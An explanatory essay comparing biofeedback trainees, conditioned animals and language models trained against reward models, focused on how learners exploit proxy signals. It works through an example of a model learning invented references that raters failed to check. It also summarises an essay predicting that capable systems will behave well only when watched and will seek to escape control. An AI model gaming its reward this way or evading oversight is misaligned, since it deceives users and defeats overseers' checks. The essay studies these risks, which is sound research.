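# What biofeedback and operant conditioning say about exploitation of reward models

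## The training loop shared by biofeedback, operant conditioning and reward models

In biofeedback, people watch or hear a live measurement of their own bodies and learn to change it. The measurement may be heart rate, muscle tension, skin temperature or, in neurofeedback, brain activity. *Integrated use of biofeedback and neurofeedback techniques in treating pathological conditions* (Tosti, Corrado and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a form of operant conditioning, in which the consequences of behaviour change how often it occurs. AI developers train language models in much the same way. A second model, the reward model, scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common.

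In each case the trainer wants a change that is hard to measure, the target, and so rewards a quantity that is easier to measure, the signal or proxy. A clinician who wants a child to pay attention for longer rewards changes in a voltage on the scalp, and a developer who wants truthful and useful answers rewards a high score. A learner can often raise the signal without producing the target, and any way of doing so is an unintended route. Learning such a route because it is rewarded is proxy exploitation, which AI researchers call reward hacking when the learner is an AI system.

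Psychologists have studied for more than a century how reward changes behaviour, and clinicians have used reward to train brain rhythms since the 1960s. How much of their experience applies to AI depends on how closely each part of their training loops matches its counterpart in AI training.

### A pigeon in a chamber

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who introduced the word "operant", centred his science on a small closed box. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* describes one that is ventilated and dimly lit from the ceiling, with a disk on which the experimenter can project coloured lights from behind. When the pigeon pecks the disk, a switch closes and some grain comes within reach for a few seconds. The experimenter is interested in the probability that the bird will peck, but nobody can observe a probability directly, so the article uses a practical, countable substitute,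 the frequency of responses.

The contingency is the rule that determines which behaviour produces reward, and when. In this box, a peck might bring grain while the disk is red and nothing while it is green. *Person, Population, Mechanism* sets out Skinner's three-term formula for such a rule: a stimulus that sets the occasion (the red disk), a response (the peck) and a reinforcing stimulus (the grain). A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Grain is therefore a reinforcer only if pecking increases, which may not happen if the bird has just eaten its fill.

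*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) recounts how Skinner separated behaviour that a stimulus elicits, as in Ivan Pavlov's experiments on reflexes, from behaviour that an animal emits with no detectable trigger. Operant conditioning works on emitted behaviour. The peck is an example, because the red light does not trigger it the way a puff of air triggers a blink. The animal must act first, and the consequence then makes that kind of action more or less likely.

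Skinner defined an operant by its effect rather than its form. When a bird pecks a switch for grain, the apparatus registers only that the switch has closed, so a hard peck, a soft peck, a peck from either side or a blow from the wing would all bring grain. An operant is therefore "a class, of which a response is an instance or member", according to a line from *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 5* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation posted in 2018. *Response Classes* also says that psychologists customarily group responses by their function, meaning their effect on the environment. The response class contains every behaviour that satisfies the contingency, however different those behaviours look. An experimenter who has only a neat peck with the beak in mind still reinforces the whole class, including blows from the wing.

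### A person watching their own EEG

Clinicians record an electroencephalogram (EEG) through electrodes on the scalp. According to Tosti and colleagues' history, researchers in the 1930s used Pavlovian conditioning to teach people to block alpha waves, one of the brain's slower rhythms. A 1941 study showed that people could suppress the rhythm voluntarily. Neurofeedback as clinicians now practise it began in the 1960s, when several groups turned the recording itself into a reward.

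In a typical session, electrodes pick up a voltage, and software isolates one frequency band, computes its amplitude and compares the result with a threshold. When the amplitude passes the threshold, a tone sounds or a figure in a video game moves forward. The trainee tries strategies such as relaxing, concentrating or picturing a beach, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever they were doing when the tone sounded. The tone works because the trainee wants to succeed; it has no value in itself, unlike grain for a hungry bird.

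The training changes the trainee's nervous system. Researchers have proposed that feedback strengthens the connections between nerve cells that were active at the time, though Tosti and colleagues think that other mechanisms probably play a part too. The feedback signal is a band's amplitude at one electrode, but the clinician wants a change in brain activity that improves attention, sleep or seizures. The signal may not reflect brain activity, since tension in the muscles of the head also produces a voltage at the electrodes, and a change in brain activity may not bring the improvement.

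Physiology sometimes gives a good reason to expect the signal to follow the target, as it does for skin temperature. Under stress, the sympathetic nerves release norepinephrine, which narrows the small vessels in the fingers, so less blood arrives and the skin cools. The branch of the nervous system that promotes relaxation has no nerves running to these vessels and cannot widen them. According to Tosti and colleagues, a trainee who wants warmer fingers therefore has to reduce the stress response. That reasoning is sound for changes that start inside the nervous system, but a warm room also raises the reading.

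### A language model scored by a reward model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then continue any text, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers next treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output, and use reward to shift those probabilities.

The reward has to come from somewhere, and people cannot read millions of answers. So the developers collect a limited number of human judgements and fit a reward model to them. Raters see a prompt x with two answers, y₁ and y₂, and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers y₁:

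P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The finished model will score any text, including text unlike anything the raters saw, for which no human judgement supports the score.

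The scores then drive the training of the policy. In its simplest form, each round has four steps. The policy receives a prompt x and samples an answer y. The reward model scores the answer, giving a reward R. The computer works out in which direction to move the policy's parameters, θ, to make that same answer more probable. Then it moves them in that direction by an amount that depends on the reward:

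θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y for prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which its logarithm rises fastest. The step size α is a small number that controls how much each update changes the policy. The baseline b is a reference level, often the average reward for answers to the same prompt. The update makes an answer more probable if R is above b and less probable if R is below b. This is a policy-gradient update, and the methods used in practice build on it.

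Subtracting the baseline b reduces noise in the updates without adding bias, as long as b does not depend on which answer the policy sampled. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so a push that treats every answer alike cancels out on average. The baseline does create a small mismatch with the pigeon, because the counterpart of a reinforcer in the update is R − b, not R. Every delivery of grain can strengthen pecking, but an answer with a positive score becomes less likely if that score is below b.

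Some developers replace the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks an output right or wrong. The rest of the loop stays the same, and would run unchanged if the reward R came from a coin toss.

| Part of the loop | Pigeon in a chamber | Person watching their EEG | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Light on the disk | Display and instructions | Prompt |
| Behaviour | Any movement of the bird | Anything the person does or thinks | Text of an answer |
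| Signal | Closures of a switch | Amplitude of a frequency band | Reward model's score |
| Contingency | A closure under red light brings grain | Amplitude above a threshold brings a tone | A score above the baseline brings a positive update |
| Reinforcer | Grain | Tone, for someone who wants to succeed | R − b |
| What changes | The bird's nervous system | The trainee's nervous system | The parameters θ |
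| Target | Pecking with the beak | Altered brain activity and, through it, better attention or health | Truthful, useful answers |
| An unintended route | Striking the disk with a wing | Tensing muscles of the head | Wording that wins points without improving the answer |

### Why unintended routes come with the method

Skinner defined an operant as a class of responses that satisfy the same reward contingency. If reward strengthens the whole class, it strengthens unintended ways of satisfying the contingency just as it strengthens the behavior the trainer wanted.

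For the language model, the arithmetic makes this visible. Suppose that for some prompt the policy chooses among a handful of answers and holds one adjustable number for each, its preference, which a standard formula (the soft-max) converts into a probability. The average push that a policy-gradient update gives to the preference for answer k is then

α × π(k) × (r(k) − r̄)

where π(k) is the answer's current probability, r(k) its score and r̄ the average score over all answers. Take three answers. A careful, correct one has probability 0.50 and scores 2. A plainly wrong one has probability 0.49 and scores 0. A wrong one that cites impressive but invented references has probability 0.01 and scores 4, because the raters behind the reward model seldom checked references. The average score is 1.04. Leaving out α, the pushes are +0.48 for the careful answer, −0.51 for the plainly wrong one and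 +0.03 for the fabricated one.

So at first, training mostly does what the developer hoped. The careful answer gains probability quickly, while the fabricated one, which has the highest score, gains slowly because the policy seldom produces it. If training continues long enough and the fabricated answer's share keeps growing, the average score rises above 2, the careful answer's score, and the update starts to make the careful answer less likely. The expression includes only each answer's probability and score, not whether the developer wanted it.

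Neither account requires the learner to plan anything. In *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016), Skinner traced behaviour to the past consequences of similar behaviour, not to future ones. The policy-gradient update likewise uses only rewards already received. A trainee may tense their forehead without knowing that this fools the equipment, and a model may come to invent references without anything like an intention to deceive. Some learners do understand the contingency, which probably changes what they do, but exploitation can begin without that understanding.

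### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A trainer might hope to escape the problem by choosing a better signal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what such a signal would have to be like. They compare two reward functions, the true one and the proxy, across a set of policies in a given environment. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one function, and J₂(π) for the total under the other. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

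J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of measures is hackable if some change of policy within the set looks like an improvement by one measure but is a loss by the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, since it never ranks a worse job above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values at 2. Small changes in the owner's tastes can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot can safely count all rooms as equal. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the robot can't safely do this, because it would choose the attic and bedroom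 together (worth 2.5) over the kitchen alone. A proxy can safely leave out some tasks only if together they matter no more than any single task it rewards.

Over the set of all policies that involve chance, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every proxy can be hacked except in two cases. In the first, the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. In the second, which is useless in practice, one of the two functions values all policies equally.

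The proof is simple in outline for policies that can remember the past. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies. Choosing between these two with a single weighted coin toss at the start gives mixtures of every quality in between, and each reward function places every other policy somewhere on this scale. Suppose a policy sits 40% of the way up by the proxy and 60% by the true reward. A fair coin gives a mixture at 50% on both, so the proxy ranks the mixture above the policy while the true reward ranks it below, and the two reward functions are a hackable pair. This can be avoided only if both functions put every policy at the same place on the scale, which means they rank all policies identically. The same result holds for memoryless policies, but the argument is longer.

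A language model samples its words, so it is a policy of this kind, and its reward model is almost certainly hackable. This is less alarming than it sounds, because one bad pair of policies is enough to make a reward model hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues say that their strict definitions weaken the practical conclusion, but they still suggest treating learned reward functions as aids to training a policy and not as specifications to optimise. Since nearly every proxy is hackable, a trainer cannot use the definition to predict which unintended route a learner will find, how soon, or whether the habit will last. Experiments can answer those questions, and many of the experiments so far have been done on pigeons, rats and patients.

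### Earlier comparisons

The two fields resemble each other because the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, borrowed from theories of animal learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto devote a chapter of the field's standard textbook to psychology. They match algorithms that predict events with Pavlovian conditioning, and algorithms that choose actions with operant conditioning. Like the animals in the classic experiments, the algorithms try different actions, compare the results and associate the successful actions with particular situations.

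Sutton and Barto's aim is engineering, and they do not call the algorithms models of animals. In the 2018 edition they wrote that modelling of experiments on reinforcement schedules, Skinner's speciality, was not well developed. They also point out that reward in an algorithm is a number, not an object like food, and they doubt that an animal's brain contains a single master reward signal.

In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) asks what the success of deep learning implies for associationism, the old view that minds learn by gradually forming and adjusting associations. He finds modest support for it, because one slow, error-driven mechanism works for language, images and games. In his account, reinforcement learning is the closest relative of operant conditioning. But he limits the parallel to the learning mechanism. The networks have built-in structure that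 no associationist foresaw, and what a trained model does when it works through a problem looks more like reasoning than conditioning. When a model exploits a proxy, reward may have selected that behaviour much as it would in a pigeon, but the behaviour can be far more elaborate.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, uses the likeness between reinforcement learning and behaviourism as a criticism. He is replying to a paper in which Sutton and three colleagues proposed that maximising reward could give rise to every ability we associate with intelligence. Sutton's group said this was not behaviourism, because their agents build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists never ruled out internal states, that stimuli and responses correspond directly to states and actions, and that reinforcement learning therefore inherits behaviourism's gaps. One of his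 examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. Sutton's group had proposed that such a robot would have to learn perception, language and tact with children. Glukhov objects that it could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family, and that only rules from outside the reward would stop it. His larger claim, that reward cannot account for intelligence, is open to dispute, but the example does not depend on it. It shows that a response class can include behaviour nobody had in mind as well as the behaviour the designer intended.

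*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) takes the argument furthest. It calls any reward function that depends only on visible actions and their results "behaviorist", and it includes reward models because they read only the model's text. Under such a function, punishing lies amounts to punishing only the lies that someone catches. The essay therefore predicts that very capable systems will learn to behave well only where they might be caught, and will look for chances to escape control. The premise restates the response-class argument and is hard to fault. The prediction requires much more, particularly an assumption about how the lesson generalises from small undetected lies to large crimes, and animal conditioning experiments offer little evidence on this.

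*Machine Psychology* (2024), which brings operant conditioning into research on general AI, defines it by function, as a change in behaviour due to regularities between behaviour and stimuli, and leaves the internal machinery open. A policy-gradient update fits that definition, which partly answers a possible objection to all these writers, that neurons and gradients are too different to compare. A particular finding about pigeons or patients still may not hold for models, because some findings result from the contingency and others from traits of the animal.

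### Where the loops differ

Reward can only select from what a learner already does. In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes, where they clawed, bit and scratched until one of these movements happened to open the door. These behaviours were largely innate. A language model's initial behaviours come from pretraining, so they include much of what people do in writing, such as flattery and bluffing. A pigeon has to discover unintended ways to earn reward by chance, but a model may start with a fair number of them because people already worked them out and wrote them down. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* adds that pretraining, not reward, was still the source of most of what language models could do in 2025, and that good behaviour learned in pretraining may wear away as training by reward grows.

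Animals and patients also differ from models in having bodies. A full pigeon stops working for grain and a bored trainee stops trying, but high scores keep reinforcing a policy however many it has received. Animals and patients can also use their muscles, eyes and breath to get the reward, which a system that produces only text cannot do. A developer can save a copy of a model's parameters and restore it when training goes wrong, which is impossible with a patient's brain. The developer can also limit how far updates move the model from its starting point. According to the 2025 essay on “behaviorist” rewards, such limits keep models that learn from human feedback out of degenerate habits, like repeating one word forever.

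The loops also differ in how many responses they handle at once. A pigeon makes one response at a time, and if it uses its wing once in a thousand responses, a whole session may pass without an instance for the grain to strengthen. A training run samples many answers to each of many prompts and combines the results. In a batch of 4,096 answers, a habit with a frequency of one in a thousand will turn up about four times, and the update will act on all four at once. *Response Classes* raises the puzzle of where a class of responses exists before the animal has responded, since responses come singly and never recur exactly. In a language model, the class exists, in a sense, in the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer before it writes any of them. A developer who suspects an unintended route can therefore, in principle, check how likely a given instance of it is before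 the model has ever produced it.

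## How biofeedback trainees move the signal by an unintended route

Muscle tension in the head can pass for brain activity in an EEG, and it affects the faster rhythms most. The electrical signal from muscles (EMG) has most of its power between 20 and 150 Hz, so it can mask brain rhythms in that range.

### An experiment on the beta rhythm

*Beware* (2017), a study from the Nencki Institute of Experimental Biology in Warsaw, describes trainees who raised a fast EEG rhythm with their muscles. The researchers randomly assigned 14 of 32 healthy male students to training meant to strengthen the beta1 rhythm (15 to 22 Hz), which researchers have linked to attention. The other 18 were controls. Six of them earned rewards for lowering the same rhythm, and 12 received sham feedback, a display that moved independently of their own EEG. The students did not know that a sham group existed. The software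 also hid it from the professional trainers by labelling every sham session as one of the two real kinds.

Each student had eight sessions over one to two months, each with ten three-minute blocks. The software averaged the amplitude of the 15–22 Hz band over four electrodes and about two seconds of recording. On the screen, four green dots moved towards the centre of a shooting target as the amplitude approached a threshold. Black rings appeared when the amplitude reached 43% of the threshold, and a red ring signalled success at 75%. The trainers adjusted the threshold by hand to keep the rate of reward fairly constant, so a student whose amplitude rose soon had to reach a higher threshold. They also told the students to sit still, and stepped in when they noticed too much movement.

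The researchers nearly missed the muscle activity too, and found it only when they looked at the raw traces. Their cleaning programs discarded stretches of recording that strayed far from the usual level, but in some students muscle activity made up most of the signal and so set that level. Three judges then sorted the students into muscle users and others, and the researchers repeated the sorting with two statistical methods that used only the amplitude between 22 and 45 Hz. All the methods agreed on 31 of the 32 students.

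Seven of the 14 students in beta training were muscle users. Over an average session, their amplitude in the rewarded band (15–22 Hz) rose from 0.58 to 1.59 standard deviations above the average for all participants. Their amplitude in the unrewarded band between 22 and 45 Hz rose about as much, from 0.77 to 1.81. Muscle activity covers both bands, so it explains the parallel rise better than a trained 15–22 Hz rhythm would. The other seven trainees and the controls showed no gain in either band. The researchers say they would have reported a successful training if they hadn't noticed the muscle activity.

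The researchers formed the two subgroups after seeing the recordings, so the difference in amplitude between them comes partly from the sorting itself. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable. Seven of the 14 students rewarded for more beta used their muscles, against one of the 18 controls, whose muscle activity did not change systematically during the sessions. If the reward had made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about six times in a thousand. The muscle users' amplitude was high throughout the training and did not climb steadily from session to session, which suggests that they learned to use their muscles early and did so in each session. Muscle activity may have hidden some growth in the brain rhythm, but the recordings cannot show whether it did.

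Afterwards, the researchers asked the students what they had tried. Four of the seven trainees who used their muscles mentioned changing their muscle tension, as did one of the seven without muscle activity. The other three who used their muscles either had not noticed doing so or did not mention it. Students also described solving logic puzzles, picturing places, looking at one point and singing in their heads.

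The trainees' opinions of the training had little to do with its actual effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, the controls rated its effectiveness at 4.17, the muscle users at 3.29 and the remaining trainees at 3.00. Thirteen of the 18 controls said it had helped them outside the sessions, compared with two of the seven in each of the other groups. All three groups believed that their control over the dots had improved, although a program had moved the dots for most of the controls. The researchers suspect a placebo effect. Among the muscle users, the four who mentioned muscle tension averaged 3.00 and the other three 3.67. (The article's text describes this difference the other way round, but only this reading fits the group's average.) With so few people, the gap means little. The ratings show that a trainer cannot find out which route a trainee took by asking whether the training worked.

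### Muscles, eyes and breath in other kinds of training

Some trainees start with their muscles and later give them up. A brain-computer interface lets a person operate a device with brain signals, and its main purpose is to help people who cannot use their muscles. McFarland, Sarnacki and colleagues (2004), in *Brain-computer interface (BCI) operation*, followed seven new users through their first ten sessions. A cursor crossed the screen at a steady speed, and the user had to steer it up or down into a target by changing the amplitude of a rhythm over the sensorimotor cortex, the part of the brain that handles movement and touch. The computer set each vertical movement, ΔV, by the rule

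ΔV = b(S − a)

where S is the current amplitude, b is a gain and a is the average amplitude over recent trials with both targets. Subtracting a meant that a permanently tense forehead gained the user nothing. To steer with muscles, a user had to tense for one target and relax for the other.

McFarland and colleagues recorded from 64 places on the scalp, which helped them tell brain activity from muscle activity. A sensorimotor rhythm has a narrow frequency band and is strongest over the sensorimotor cortex, while facial muscle activity spreads over many frequencies and is strongest near the forehead. Three users controlled the cursor with brain activity almost from the start. Two others began with muscle activity but had switched to brain activity by the tenth session, and their accuracy rose from 68% to 96% and from 59% to 80%.

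The last two users never learned to control the cursor with brain activity. In the first session, their muscles seem to have moved it to the target, and they scored 78% and 68%, which put one of them ahead of both users who learned gradually. As the muscle activity faded, the two users' accuracy fell to 58% and 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. McFarland and colleagues picked some of the seven users to illustrate different patterns, so four out of seven is not an estimate of how common muscle activity is. Muscle activity had already misled at least one other team, whose 1999 brain-computer interface study was retracted a year later after a fuller analysis of the signals.

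Gamma rhythms, above about 30 Hz, lie well within the frequency range of muscle activity. In *EEG-Neurofeedback Targeting Gamma Oscillations at the Parieto-Occipital Region Reduces Pain Perception* (*eLife*, 2026, published with its reviews), 88 healthy people received real or sham feedback on gamma power at one electrode. The researchers classed trainees as responders if their gamma power was higher after training than before. Of the 44 people who had real feedback, 23 were responders, and they reported less pain from laser pulses than 23 matched people from the sham group.

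The team had recorded EMG from the back of the neck in its second group of participants and found no correlation with gamma power. One reviewer replied that a single neck channel cannot exclude muscle activity, because several muscle groups can contaminate the signal and changes in posture, facial tension or breathing may affect it. Two reviewers also objected that the main analysis covered only people selected for the very change that the training was supposed to cause. If gamma power had drifted at random, about half of the trainees would have counted as responders, and 23 of the 44 did. The researchers agreed that their control for muscle activity was limited and promised to report results for everyone. Nobody has shown that these trainees used their muscles, but the reviewers' concern was reasonable because every trainee whose signal rose in the Nencki experiment had used muscles to raise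 it.

The eyes matter more for slower rhythms. The alpha rhythm (8 to 13 Hz) is strongest at the back of the head and, in most people, grows when they close their eyes. Biswas and Ray (2019), in *Alpha Neurofeedback Has a Positive Effect*, played 24 people a tone whose pitch rose with their alpha power. Participants kept their eyes open for the first 15 seconds of each 50-second trial, then closed them. In one representative participant, alpha power roughly tripled, rising by about 5 decibels, as soon as the eyes closed. Feedback did not raise eyes-closed alpha power any further over the roughly hour-and-a-half experiment, but it did help people whose alpha tended to fade during a trial to sustain it for longer.

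Alpha power rose gradually across trials when participants had their eyes open, but Biswas and Ray hesitate to attribute the rise to the feedback. They had little control over what people did in that phase, and some participants may have started with strategies that lowered their alpha. Everyone closed their eyes on instruction, so nobody could gain an advantage by doing so. In a training programme that left the choice open, someone could raise their alpha just by closing their eyes and would look like an exceptionally quick learner.

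Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen instead of electrical activity, so it does not pick up voltages from muscles, but breathing can still interfere with it. Breathing changes carbon dioxide levels in the blood, which widens or narrows the brain's blood vessels. Jones, Minati and colleagues (2015), in *Neuroanatomical substrates for the volitional regulation of heart rate*, scanned 15 healthy adults and found that changes in breathing correlated with activity in the posterior insula, a region that receives information about the state of the body. Other researchers have targeted the neighbouring anterior insula with fMRI neurofeedback. A trainee might therefore be able to move such a signal by breathing differently. The correlation does not prove this, since the insula may have been sensing the breaths, and Jones and colleagues were not giving feedback on brain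 activity.

### The dispute over heart rate

Breathing was also central to a much older argument about whether reward can act directly on the heart. The heart beats faster when a person breathes in or tenses their muscles, and slower when they breathe out or relax. A trainee rewarded for a faster pulse may therefore learn only to breathe or tense differently. Many psychologists thought this was the only way reward could change heart rate, because they believed operant conditioning worked only on the skeletal muscles, which people move at will. They thought the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the internal organs, could learn only by Pavlovian conditioning.

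The American psychologist Neal Miller suspected that reward could train the organs too, and his former student Edgar Coons describes the attempts to prove it in a memoir (Coons, 2014, in *Neal E. Miller*). In 1967 Miller and Alfredo Carmona reported that thirsty dogs could learn to increase or decrease their salivation to get water. But the dogs that salivated more held their heads and tails high, while those that salivated less let them droop. The water may have rewarded a posture, and that posture, or a mood that went with it, may have changed how much the dogs salivated.

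To rule out that possibility, Miller's laboratory used curare, a drug that paralyses the skeletal muscles but not the muscles of the internal organs. A paralysed rat cannot change its posture or tense its legs, and a ventilator sets its breathing. Leo DiCara and others in the laboratory rewarded some paralysed rats for a faster heartbeat and others for a slower one, using pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats' heart rates seemed to change dramatically in the rewarded direction.

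The Society for Neuroscience's obituary *Neal Elgar Miller* counts twenty positive studies of this kind from his laboratory between 1966 and 1974. They covered heart rate, blood pressure, urine output and contractions of the stomach, colon and uterus. In 1968 DiCara and Miller reported that rats had learned to make the blood vessels in their two ears respond differently. General excitement could hardly explain this, because it should affect both ears alike. The press publicized the medical promise of the work.

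Then the effects shrank and eventually disappeared. Miller and his colleague Barry Dworkin tried to find out why the early experiments had succeeded. According to the Society for Neuroscience, they used 2,040 rats in a series of small experiments, usually with two to five animals each. They could not restore the effect, and took pains to publicise the failure. Miller concluded that "visceral learning remains an open question". He and Dworkin regarded direct learning by the internal organs as unproven, but did not claim to have disproved it.

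That verdict was fair, because curare and artificial ventilation both affect heart rate. Small differences in procedure could therefore hide a learned change or mimic one, which is a reason to doubt the twenty successes as much as the later failures. Coons adds that paralysis may have distracted the rats too much for them to learn.

Even if the experiments had succeeded reliably, they would not have shown that reward trained heart rate directly. Curare blocks the signal from nerve to muscle, but it does not stop the brain from issuing commands. A paralysed rat may still try to struggle, and its brain may speed up the heart in preparation. Reward could then strengthen the attempt to struggle, which would raise the heart rate.

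Researchers cannot ethically paralyse volunteers for this purpose, so they try to hold the other routes steady. *Voluntary Heart Rate Control During Static Muscular Effort* (Clemens and Shattock, 1979) reports an experiment in which men were trained to raise and lower their heart rates, then did so while gripping with a set force, up to half of their maximum. The men could still change their heart rates substantially when instructed. Effort in the gripping hand is therefore unlikely to have caused the changes, though the men could have tensed other muscles or altered their breathing.

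Jones and colleagues asked participants in a scanner to breathe at a constant rate. Heart rate averaged 76 beats per minute when participants tried to raise it and 72 when they tried to lower it, with no significant change in breathing rate. But participants could have breathed more deeply without breathing more often, so breathing could still have caused the difference. Heart rates were much the same whether participants saw true feedback, randomly moving feedback or no feedback. They could already shift their heart rate a little, and feedback did not measurably improve this ability during the session.

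### Does the most controllable component get trained?

The Nencki researchers offer a general explanation for their result. When a signal mixes several components, they argue in *Beware*, the most controllable one will very probably become the basis of the learning. They point to earlier experiments in which people changed muscle activity through feedback more easily than EEG. The idea is plausible, but it becomes circular if "most controllable" just means whatever people end up controlling. A toy model can give the phrase a more definite meaning. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any recording. Suppose that

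signal = brain + 5 × muscle

Before training, the brain and muscle components vary randomly and independently around their usual levels, with a standard deviation of 1 for the brain component and 2 for the muscle component. The trainee's reward equals the signal. After each moment, each component's usual level shifts in proportion to the reward times the component's deviation from that level. The usual level therefore rises for a component that tends to be high when reward is high.

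Over many moments, the average of reward times a component's deviation is that component's covariance with the signal. This is 1² = 1 for the brain and 5 × 2² = 20 for the muscle. Ignoring the learning rate, which is the same for both, we expect brain activity to rise by 1 unit and muscle activity by 20. The signal then rises by 1 + 5 × 20 = 101, and 100/101 of that rise, or 99%, comes from the muscle.

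A component with weight w in the signal and spread σ moves by wσ² and adds w²σ² to the signal, so weight and spread count equally towards its contribution. How controllable a component is therefore depends on how strongly the signal registers it and how much the trainee already varies it, both of which a trainer can measure before training begins. A trainee who listens to the tone learns a lot about their muscles but almost nothing about their brain. If both components vary along a bell curve, the signal is above average in 97% of the moments when the muscle is tenser than usual, but in only 53% of the moments when the brain component is higher than usual.

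The result depends little on the exact learning rule. A policy-gradient update for the average level of such a component would divide each change by σ², giving changes of 1 and 5, and the muscle would still supply 96% of the rise (25/26). A reward model can create the same imbalance if its score depends on both an answer's correctness and its length. If the sampled answers to a prompt differ a lot in length but only a little in correctness, and length has a fair weight in the score, most of the rise in reward will come from length.

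The model correctly predicts that the sham group in the Nencki results would not change on average, because the covariances are zero when reward does not depend on the signal. But it also predicts that every beta trainee will become a muscle user, and seven of them, half the group, did not. Those seven may have hardly varied their muscle tension to begin with, but that would not explain why they showed no gain at all. With a muscle spread of 0.1 instead of 2, the muscle's share of the rise would fall to 20%, and the brain component should have supplied the rest. The simplest fix is to drop the assumption that both components learn at the same rate. The beta rhythm may respond to reward very slowly, or not at all within eight sessions.

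The model also fails when a component reacts to the training itself. McFarland and colleagues found that, in the two users who switched from muscle to brain activity, muscle activity that varied with the target was much stronger on misses than on hits. They think this activity reflected frustration. If so, the users were not tensing their muscles to steer, and reward did not sustain the tension. The researchers also urged users with muscle activity to relax, and the model does not account for such instructions.

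Frustration can also link the two components, since McFarland and colleagues note that it may weaken EEG rhythms generally while tensing the muscles. Suppose the brain and muscle components have a correlation of −0.2, which makes their covariance −0.4. The expected change in the brain component becomes 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1, while the muscle component still rises by 19.6. The signal rises by 97, so the display would show great progress even though the brain rhythm had weakened.

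Real muscles tire, and a relaxed muscle has little tension left to lose. Under the model, the six controls rewarded for less beta should have relaxed as strongly as the others tensed, but they showed no such change. A researcher could test the rest of the idea by measuring how much each person's muscle tension varies before training and checking whether that variation predicts who will use their muscles to move the signal.

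### When the body is the intended route

Whether a bodily route counts as unintended depends on the target. Heart-rate-variability biofeedback trains people to increase the variation in the time between heartbeats. Trainees deliberately slow their breathing while watching their heart rate or its variability on a display (Laborde, 2021, *Psychophysiological effects of slow-paced breathing at six cycles per minute*). The heart speeds up with each in-breath and slows with each out-breath, and slow breathing makes these swings larger. Jones and colleagues had to hold breathing constant because they wanted to know what the brain was doing, but in this training, slow breathing is the skill that trainers teach.

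Relaxing the muscles can be an equally legitimate way to strengthen the alpha rhythm. *Beware* cites experiments in which feedback for muscle relaxation raised alpha power at least as much as direct alpha training did. In one, heart and breathing rates confirmed that people had relaxed, and the participants found the muscle training easier. The Nencki researchers conclude that muscle feedback is a valid replacement for alpha training. It would make no sense as a replacement for their own beta training, because the muscular route there required students to tense up and the aim was better attention.

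Miller's later work with patients shows that the route can matter little to the person in training. After the failure with rats, he turned to people whose spinal cords had been severed by gunshot wounds. Their blood pressure was so low that they fainted whenever they sat or stood up. According to Coons, the patients watched amplified readings of their heart rate and blood pressure, and at first they raised the pressure by thinking emotional, often erotic, thoughts. With practice they could raise it without those thoughts. The increases became large enough for them to sit up without fainting and to go to plays and ball games.

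Nobody knows how the patients raised their blood pressure, because the injury had cut the nerves that normally raise it. Coons mentions the vagus nerve, substances carried in the blood and slight remaining control of breathing as possible explanations. The patients could sit up whatever the mechanism, but if it was breathing, they are poor evidence that reward acts directly on the internal organs, which was Miller's original question.

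The same reasoning applies to a brain-computer interface. A cursor that responds to a tense forehead may work for a user who can tense it reliably, but not for someone whose face is paralysed.

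## When the signal improves and the target does not

To find out whether training has worked, a researcher has to measure the target as well as the signal. Either can improve without the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Target improves | Target does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Signal improves | Both: the result the trainer hoped for | Signal only: the learner found an unintended route, or the signal has little influence on the target |
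| Signal does not improve | Target only: something other than the signal helped | Neither: the training had no visible effect |

The signal can improve without the target for two reasons. Trainees may contaminate the recording, as the Warsaw students did by tensing their muscles, which a cleaner recording would have exposed. Trainees may also strengthen the beta rhythm itself and still pay no better attention, in which case a cleaner recording would not help.

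Improvement also has to be judged against a comparison group, because people tend to seek treatment when their headaches are unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later without it. Holroyd, Martin and Nash, in *Psychological Treatments of Tension-Type Headaches*, list average improvements of 48% with muscle (EMG) biofeedback, 16% with placebo treatments and 1% among people who only kept a record of their headaches. Biofeedback therefore looks 47 percentage points better than record-keeping but only 32 points better than a placebo. These gaps are rough, because the averages come from different experiments and the placebo groups ranged from 70% worse to 74% better.

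### Headaches that improve whichever way the muscles go

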